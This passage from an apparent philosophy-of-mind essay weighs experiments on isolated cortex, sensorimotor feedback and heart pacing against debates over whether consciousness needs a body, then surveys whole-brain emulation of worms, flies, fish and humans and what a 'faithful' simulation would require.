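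In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group, with 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy volunteers. They looked at the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people remember, look ahead or daydream. They could examine this network in the isolated hemisphere of only eight patients, because the others had too much damage to it. In those eight, activity at the back of the network rose and fell with activity at the front, much as it did in the volunteers. Normally, activity in some regions outside the network falls when activity within it rises, but this relation was weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

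Bauer and colleagues think that a default-mode network is necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. Even its necessity is doubtful, because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, the network can break down under psychedelic drugs while people are having vivid experiences. They also point out that it can survive deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma. The scans also can't show whether the isolated cortex was in something like sleep. The researchers told the participants not to fall asleep, but only the connected hemisphere could follow that instruction.

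Colombo and colleagues addressed this question with scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from ten children, made before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the side and back of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were two to eleven years old at the first recording, and the second was made seven months to nearly three years after the operation. Each recording included at least three minutes in which the child was awake and resting, with no epileptic discharges.

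The researchers measured how the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, a simple model of the fall is

P(f) = A × fᵝ,

where A is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. If β is −1, the power at 10 cycles a second is a tenth of the power at 1 cycle a second. If β is −2, it is a hundredth, and if β is −3, a thousandth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity makes up more of the signal, as it does in deep sleep and under anaesthetic. Earlier studies had tested the measure on people with locked-in syndrome and people dreaming under the drug ketamine, so it doesn't simply detect whether someone can respond.

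After surgery, β was more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. In the other hemisphere, it became more negative in only five, and the average change was not statistically significant. Colombo and colleagues then compared the patients with 44 healthy children recorded both awake and asleep. β in the patients' connected hemispheres matched that of the healthy children when awake. In the isolated cortex, it fell between the values for the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest, although the patients were awake and some of the younger ones may have been watching cartoons.

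The isolated cortex wasn't in ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's, and it had no sleep spindles, which are brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues conclude that it probably had reduced awareness or none. They are cautious because people with a rare genetic condition called Angelman syndrome can be conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves. Recordings from the scalp may also miss small regions that are more awake. Activity in the diseased cortex was already somewhat slow before the operation.

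This result doesn't show that cortex needs a body to be conscious, because the surgeons cut the cortex's links with the thalamus and brainstem as well as its links with the body. The healthy hemisphere lost its connections with the isolated one but kept those with the thalamus and brainstem, and its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slowing in the isolated cortex mainly to the loss of signals from beneath it. A brainbound philosopher can say that the isolated tissue was only part of a brain, and that a whole brain might be enough for consciousness. An enactive philosopher can answer that the missing parts are the ones through which brain and body regulate each other. The operation cuts the links with deeper brain regions and with the body together, so the result doesn't favour either view.

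The isolated cortex still had a body, even though its nerve connections were gone. The patient's heart and lungs kept it supplied with oxygenated blood, the sort of life support that Thompson and Cosmelli think any vat would have to imitate. It had also developed as part of a child who saw, heard and moved. Colombo and colleagues mention this as a difference from cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Arguments that organoids aren't conscious because they have never had contact with a body or a world wouldn't apply to this cortex.

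### Electrical stimulation

Stimulating the brain with an electrode can make someone hear music when none is playing, so sound waves aren't necessary for that experience. From the 1930s onwards, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the cortex of awake epilepsy patients to find out which tissue was safe to remove. Stimulating the visual areas typically made patients see flashes or simple shapes. When he stimulated the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, a small minority heard music or voices or seemed to relive a scene from their past.

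These reports are better evidence than dreams in one way, because the surgeon chose when to apply the current and the patient could describe the effect immediately. They show that an event inside the brain can start an experience with no matching event outside. But the current was applied to a brain that was already awake and connected to its body, so the reports don't show that the stimulated tissue could produce the experience by itself. A patient who heard an orchestra had presumably heard one before. The current may also affect many regions besides the one under the electrode.

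Noë bets that some experiences have a purely neural basis but that full-blown, mature human experience does not, so his view is compatible with results like these. To refute him, surgeons would have to reproduce something as complex as tasting wine at dinner, and Penfield's patients usually reported brief, incomplete experiences. Clark adds that far more experiences occur with the usual contact with body and world than without it. This is a reason not to treat dreams and stimulation as typical, though it doesn't show that the contact is part of experience.

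### Images that fade

Experiments that change how movement affects sensation bear more directly on the enactive claim that two-way coupling matters. Human eyes make tiny movements even when someone stares at a single point. In one example from the early 1950s, researchers attached small optical devices to contact lenses so that an image moved exactly as the eye did. The image stayed on the same part of the retina and faded from view within seconds.

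Let p be the direction of the image and e the direction in which the eye is pointing. The position of the image on the retina is

r = p − e.

Normally p stays the same while e keeps changing slightly, so r changes too. With the device, p changes by exactly as much as e, so r stays constant.

A faded image comes back if the experimenters shift it across the retina or make it flicker, even if the viewer does nothing. Seeing therefore depends on change at the retina, which need not come from eye movements. Many visual neurons respond strongly to a change and only weakly to a steady light, so an image that stays still on the retina sends the brain a weaker signal and fades.

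Here, movement causally affects the brain's input, which is compatible with the brainbound view. A recording of the signals from a normally moving eye would include every change its movements caused. There is no reason to expect a simulation that received this recording to lose the image, even though its own commands to the eye had no effect.

### Kittens and prisms

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals must move themselves to learn to use their sight. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other around through a mechanical link, so that both saw much the same things. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides,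 but the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that moving oneself is crucial for developing visual skills.

A 1970 experiment by Hein, Held and a colleague is more useful for deciding what movement contributes. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. When they tested each eye separately, the kitten could avoid the drop only with the eye it had used while walking. It was free to move during both tests, so the loop between movement and sight was available to either eye. The eyes differed only in their past use, which must have left a trace in the kitten's nervous system.

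This supports Clark's suggestion that movement may only train the brain. The kittens needed the loop during training, and having it during the test did not make up for its earlier absence.

Other results suggest that even the training doesn't always require movement. Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens could learn to tell the deep side from the shallow side without walking if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track. Held and Hein's passengers may have paid less attention. All these tests measured what the kittens did, not how the drop looked to them, so a passenger may have seen the depth well without having learnt to guide its feet by it.

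Held also studied people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. In 1958 he and Hein found that people learnt to correct for the shift when they moved their own hand while watching it, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. In 1961 Held and Bossom found that people who walked around adapted, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair didn't. In a later version the people in the wheelchair controlled it themselves, and they still didn't adapt. So control over what they saw was not enough, at least for learning to find their direction on foot.

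Several laboratories failed to replicate the difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. How people learn to adapt is therefore disputed, but the aftereffect is less so. When people who have adapted take the prisms off, they miss in the opposite direction for a while, even though the normal relation between movement and sight has returned. As with the kittens' eyes, the present loop between movement and sight can't explain the error, so something inside the person must have changed.

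### Seeing through the skin

Unlike kittens, blind people who have learnt to perceive through a camera that stimulates their skin can say whether something looks different. Paul Bach-y-Rita's original device vibrated points on the user's back, and later versions used a small electrical pad on the tongue. Clark reports that trained users ducked when someone threw a ball at their head.

The thrown ball gives some support to Clark's view that moving the camera only trained the brain. The ball's image grows because the ball is moving, not because the user is moving the camera, so a trained user can experience looming without causing it. Noë could reply that the user still draws on implicit knowledge of how things would change with movement, but Clark says the results don't show that such knowledge plays any continuing part in the experience.

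A better test would play recorded signals on trained users' skin, so that moving the camera had no effect. If things still seemed to loom, training would be enough for that experience. If the experience went back to feeling like touch, the enactive view would seem to be right. But the brain would probably detect that the signals no longer matched its commands, and its activity would change. Clark and Block could then say that this change, not the broken loop itself, had altered the experience.

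The same problem affects any experiment that relies on people's reports. If someone says that an experience has changed, something must have changed in the brain that produced the words. So reports can show that a connection affects experience, but they can't show that it does so other than through the brain.

### A heart under outside control

Most of these experiments concern the outside world, but enactive philosophers also think the inside of the body is important. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a faster heartbeat can itself make a mouse anxious. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the mice's heart muscle and fitted the mice with small vests containing a light. Each flash passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. The researchers could make the heart race at 900 beats a minute, in half-second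 bursts, without operating on the mouse or stimulating its brain.

The racing heart didn't seem unpleasant in itself. When the mice could move between two chambers, they spent as much time in the one where the light made their hearts race as in the other. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, 16 mice with the protein spent less time in the exposed arms while the light was on than 16 mice without the protein. Light flashing 660 times a minute, which is within the normal range of a mouse's heart rate, had no such effect.

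Hsueh and colleagues then trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water, with eight animals in each group. When there were no shocks, the mice with racing hearts pressed as often as the others. When one press in ten gave a mild shock, the other mice behaved much as before, but those with racing hearts pressed less and waited longer after a shock, and three of the eight gave up before the end.

The researchers also found that the racing heart increased activity in the insula, a region of cortex that processes signals from the internal organs. When they suppressed activity at the back of the insula, the mice behaved less anxiously even though their hearts were still being paced. They conclude that we need to consider the cells of both body and brain to understand where emotional states come from.

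This result is compatible with either side of the philosophical dispute. Clark allows that the body may matter to emotion only because it "reports back" to the brain, and if so, he would expect the result with the insula. An enactive philosopher could answer that a loop stops working wherever it is broken, so silencing the insula doesn't prove that the heart was only a cause of the emotion. The researchers also measured only behaviour and brain activity, so no one can be sure what the mice felt.

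Fear normally makes the heart beat faster, and the brain then receives signals from the faster heart. In the experiment, the light set the heart's rhythm during the bursts regardless of the signals the mouse's brain sent it, so this one signal from the body was partly like a recording. It still made the mice behave more anxiously. If human hearts have a similar influence, a faithful simulation of the dinner would need the signals from the woman's heart as well as her tongue, whether they came from a simulated heart or a recording.

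## Brain simulations with and without a body

Anyone who builds a brain simulation has to decide what to do about the signals a brain normally gets from the heart, tongue and eyes. Researchers simulating worms, flies and fish have left such signals out, switched on sensory neurons directly, or given the simulated brain a body. They compare simulated nerve activity with recordings, and simulated movements with those of real animals. The results can show what a nervous system needs from a body to work, but not whether being the simulation feels like anything.

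### The 2008 roadmap

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what it would take to copy a human brain in software. They assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. They list an emulation with the same kind of subjective states as the original brain as one possible goal, but they don't examine it, because of the conceptual difficulties surrounding consciousness. Their assumption about the body therefore applies only to the emulation's behaviour.

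Sandberg and Bostrom's design has three connected programs. One models the brain and sends commands to the muscles, another models the body, which carries them out and returns sensory signals, and a third models the surroundings. A robot in the real world could replace the last two. They thought that in the short term an emulation needs a body and surroundings only to the extent that they keep the brain working. Over longer periods they expected both to matter more, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days.

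They had more trouble with the spinal cord, which holds some of what a person has learnt about moving. It has only about 13.5 million neurons, so scanning and simulating it would add very little work. With a standard cord instead, the brain might adapt, but this could take months, as rehabilitation does, and the simulated body would be practically paralysed in the meantime. A copy of only the woman's brain might therefore be unable to lift her glass at first, even with a perfect simulated arm.

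The body also affects the brain through hormones, nutrients and perhaps immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds. They expected this chemistry to be fairly simple to model compared with the brain, because the compounds' levels mostly change over seconds or longer.

They also saw a use for recorded nerve signals. A recording is the same every time, so researchers could test several versions of an emulation by playing it to each one and comparing the responses. This is a convenient test, whatever replayed input implies about experience.

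### How closely to copy the body

In 2025 researchers still disagreed about how much of the body an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two positions, both mainly about preserving a person's identity, memories and skills.

Some people want to reconstruct the original body in detail. They argue that a person's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, so skills might not survive a move to a different body. They add that hormones and other chemicals constantly alter the brain's state and the person's experience. Capturing someone's usual temperament and drives might therefore require simulating their own body chemistry.

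Their opponents think that identity depends on long-term memories and personality, which they locate in the brain. People can lose limbs or get a cochlear implant without becoming someone else. On this view, an emulation's body only has to provide a working feedback loop with the surroundings, and the emulation can adapt to that body as a brain adapts to an implant.

The second position is plausible as an account of identity but less helpful for reproducing a particular sip of wine. On this view, moods and hormonal states are passing conditions that a person can do without, but the taste of that sip was also passing. If the woman's hormones affected how the wine tasted, a copy with a generic body might still be her but taste something slightly different. A simulated brain that adapts to a new body is also no longer an exact copy of the old brain.

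Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better simulated bodies will let researchers settle these debates by experiment. Experiments could show whether a simulated pianist can still play as well with a standard pair of hands. It would be harder to find out whether the music sounded the same to the pianist, because researchers would have to rely on the pianist's reports.

### Worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons, whose connections researchers first mapped in 1986. In 2011, volunteers and scientists started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal. The project's overview, *OpenWorm*, treats the mechanics of the body as critical to understanding the worm in its environment, and describes how the team joined a model of the neurons to a model of a body moving through fluid or gel.

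Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in OpenWorm travel only from the neurons to the body. The simulated worm can still crawl, so basic movement in this model doesn't need sensory feedback, although steering towards food presumably would.

Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, added a path from the body back to the neurons, so that outside forces on the body change the neurons' activity. Their model has 279 neurons with the measured wiring, plus layers that convert neural activity into muscle forces and then into postures. When they tested it by injecting current into simulated neurons and by pushing on the simulated body, it produced typical worm movements.

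BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates the feedback between brain, body and surroundings in more detail. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel (pores that carry electrical current across the cell membrane). The body consists of 96 muscles and 3,341 tetrahedra, and it moves through a simplified fluid at 30 frames a second. The simulated worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, which changes what it senses next.

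Much of BAAIWorm, including the shapes of its neurons and their wiring, comes from measurements. But the team checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five cells and assigned values to the other neurons by grouping those with similar functions. They then adjusted the properties of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

To measure the resemblance, the team calculated how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compared the results with those from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical pair was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076). This is a fair match to the overall pattern, but far from a copy of any one worm's activity. It is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the team had adjusted the connections to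 produce the match.

When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, activity across the network changed and the worm moved forwards less well. These tests show that the wiring matters to the model, but not how much the feedback matters, because the team cut links inside the nervous system and left the link back from the body intact. A better test would leave the wiring alone and compare runs with normal feedback, no feedback and recorded feedback. Without feedback, the worm couldn't locate the chemical. With an exact recording, it should zigzag as before until something pushed it off course, and then fail to correct itself.

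### A fly's brain on its own

The adult fruit fly has a far larger nervous system than the worm, with about 140,000 neurons in its brain. Researchers have mapped all the connections among them in a wiring diagram called a connectome. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, led a team that turned this diagram into a working model without a body. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total, which leaks away over time, reaches a threshold. These simulated neurons are much simpler than real ones.

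The team switched on chosen neurons, such as those that detect sugar, and watched which others responded, including the motor neurons that move the mouthparts. They compared the results with experiments on living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain models of this kind have successfully predicted neural responses and which circuits take part in feeding and grooming.

These results give some support to the view that a disconnected brain keeps its functional role. The simulated circuit still has the tendency to extend the mouthparts in response to sugar, although it has no mouthparts and there is no sugar. But the results cover only the circuit's response to the initial signals. When a living fly extends its mouthparts, it touches the food and receives new signals, whereas the model receives only the signals the experimenter sends.

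### Flies and fish in simulated bodies

*The embodied brain* (2026) distinguishes two feedback loops that a simulated body can provide. In one, movement changes the body's signals about itself, as when bending a leg changes the signals from its joints. In the other, movement changes what the body senses of its surroundings, as when a fly turns and sees something different. In one example it describes, Wang-Chen and colleagues gave a simulated fly a visual system based on the real connectome and used that system's responses to steer the fly as it chased another fly. In another model, a fly uses vision to fly along a valley-shaped corridor.

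*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the wiring of the whole brain, not only its visual system, to control a simulated body. The model sorts the neurons into those that bring signals in, those that carry signals out, and those in between. But a controller built from the brain alone leaves out the fly's nerve cord, which does some of what our spinal cord does and contains circuits that a real fly uses to move its legs.

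Newer connectomes include the nerve cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) combines one of them with predictions of which chemical transmitter each neuron uses. Because nobody trained the model to behave like a fly, any match with a real fly's behaviour must come from the wiring and from the assumptions its builders made about neurons and muscles.

*The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but that coordination needs "stand-ins". This suggests that simple responses don't require muscles exactly like a fly's, while more complex movements require the builders to add something. The experiment changes the body but keeps the feedback, so it is more relevant to how closely to copy a body than to whether a simulation needs one.

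In 2025, Liu and colleagues published a simulation of a larval zebrafish with eyes, a body and surrounding water. They based its circuits on experiments, not on a complete connectome. Like real larvae, the simulated fish swam to keep up with a moving scene, which stops the current from carrying them away. The simulation also predicted types of neural response that the team later found in living fish. The team then built a swimming robot that used such circuits to hold its position in a real river.

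### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Realistic movement can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. Worms wriggle and have no legs, and a fly's brain is about 500 times larger than a worm's. The combination still walked like a real fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs.

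The fly's body sent readings from 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues trained this network by rewarding it for reproducing the leg movements of real flies, but they didn't train the worm's wiring. They say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, because all the learning happened in the artificial network.

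The sphinx had a real connectome, convincing behaviour and a closed loop, in which each step changed the signals that reached the worm's neurons. Yet Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless" because the worm's neurons no longer do anything they do in a worm.

They built the sphinx as a warning about a fast-growing field in which companies and universities now work. Some people have called virtual animals "emulations" or even "uploads", and Brunton and colleagues cite a post on X as an example. A video of a walking fly can't support such a claim, since a video of the sphinx looks equally good. To assess the claim, we would need to know which parts came from measurements, which came from training, and whether the animal would still walk if its wiring were scrambled. Brunton and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if its components keep their biological meaning.

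In the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing simulations of several species from 0 to 3 on ten features. None scored highly on all ten, which is another reason for caution.

### What "faithful" can mean

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation explains what is wrong with the sphinx. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at step t, I its input and O its output. Then

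x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t)).

The copy has its own state X, and its own rules F and G in place of f and g. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. This condition excludes copies that get the right outputs through G alone. The sphinx is one such copy, since f belongs to a fly and F to a worm, and training G made the outputs match.

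Like Kanai and Ma's definition, this one does not specify where the system ends. A replayed-input simulation can fully satisfy it if the system is only the woman's brain, but not if the system also includes her hand and the glass.

Researchers test brain models in at least four ways. They may check whether a model has the same connections as the animal, the same activity, the same responses to disturbance or the same behaviour in a closed loop. Existing models pass some of these tests and fail others.

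| Model | What it matches | What it lacks or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Basic crawling | Feedback from the body to the neurons |
| BAAIWorm | The rough pattern of activity, and zigzag movement in a loop | More than half of the worm's neurons, and most of its behaviour |
| Networks trained on recordings of worms | Activity, for up to about 20 seconds | The worm's wiring, senses and movements |
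| Fly brain without a body | The wiring, and many responses to switching on chosen neurons | Any effect of its outputs on its next inputs |
| Digital sphinx | A fly's walking, in a loop | A fly's nervous system |

The same connections don't guarantee the same activity. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Worms also don't need identical wiring to behave like worms, and 40 to 50 per cent of the connections can differ even among worms of the same age and sex. A model with typical wiring may therefore be faithful to the species without copying any individual, but the example of the woman's dinner requires a copy of an individual brain.

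A model can also match a brain's activity without any of the original's wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could then predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. In ZAPBench, a similar test for larval zebrafish, a model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and must predict the next thirty. Its score is the average difference between its prediction and the recording. In both tests, the model only has to predict recorded neural activity, not produce behavior, so it can succeed without a body.

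No model could match a brain's activity perfectly for long, since even the same brain responds differently when researchers repeat a trial. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest ignoring any error smaller than this natural variation, which is a sensible standard for engineering. A philosopher might still ask whether two runs within the normal range feel exactly alike, but the same question arises when one person tastes the same wine twice.

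Tests that disturb neurons come closer to measuring what most functionalists mean by organisation. Researchers can use light to activate or silence a neuron in a living animal, do the same to the matching neuron in the model, and compare the results. A model that had only learnt to continue typical recordings would probably fail this test, because switching on a single neuron would produce activity unlike any in those recordings.

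Zador and colleagues instead propose an "embodied Turing test", which tests behaviour in a loop. A virtual animal passes if it copes with new places, threats and tasks as a real one does, whatever is happening inside it. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams. The sphinx has only shown that it can walk, and it might well fail in a new setting. But a better-trained sphinx could pass with the wrong nervous system. Most functionalists would then deny that it had a fly's mental states, for the same reason that they reject Blockhead, the body controlled by spreadsheets.

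### What a human body and world would take

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for the simulated body and world of an emulated human brain. An "adequate" body and world give the brain enough of the right kinds of signals to function and act. A "convincing" body and world are difficult or impossible for the emulated person to tell from the originals. They also estimate the computing power needed to run a convincing version in real time.

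| Part | Estimated computing power |
|---|---|
| About 600 muscles, with soft tissue | About 100 TFLOPS |
| Sight, at 30 images a second | About 520 to 1,040 TFLOPS, probably an overestimate |
| Sound in a room measuring two metres each way | Up to 16 TFLOPS |
| Smell and taste | No figure |
| Convincing surroundings for all the senses | Several hundred TFLOPS |
| Brain, as a network of simple spiking neurons | 1 million TFLOPS |
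| Brain, with the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10 billion TFLOPS |

If the surroundings take 500 TFLOPS, they add only 0.05 per cent to the computing power needed for the simpler of these two brain models. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that simulating the body and world would add comparatively little. But this depends on how detailed the brain simulation needs to be. They also considered a still simpler model, which follows the average activity of groups of neurons and takes 1,000 TFLOPS. If that were enough, the surroundings would need half as much computing power as the brain.

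The figures also assume that the simulated world has to be convincing, not complete. People overlook surprisingly large errors, such as a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, so a programmer can take many shortcuts. Those shortcuts are harder to justify if the simulation must respond correctly to everything the woman might do. The method behind the figure for sound needs up to 2 TFLOPS per cubic metre. Applied to all the air within 500 metres of her, in case she shouts and the sound echoes off a distant wall, it would need about 500 million TFLOPS, or 500 times as much as simulating the simpler brain. Other methods need less computing power, but the comparison shows how quickly the requirement grows when the simulated world has to cover events that never happen.

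Wine is one of the harder things to simulate convincingly, because eating and drinking combine taste with smell and texture. Taste alone looks easy to simulate, since the tongue has only a handful of receptor types. Sandberg and Bostrom thought simulating a plausible meal might require an especially detailed physical model of what is in the mouth.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a simple human brain model. The supercomputer El Capitan can perform more than 1.5 million TFLOPS, although memory and the links between processors still limit large simulations. Researchers are much further from having the data such a model would need. The largest piece of human brain they have imaged in enough detail to see its connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains some 16,000 neurons, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked the tracing of only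 104 of them.
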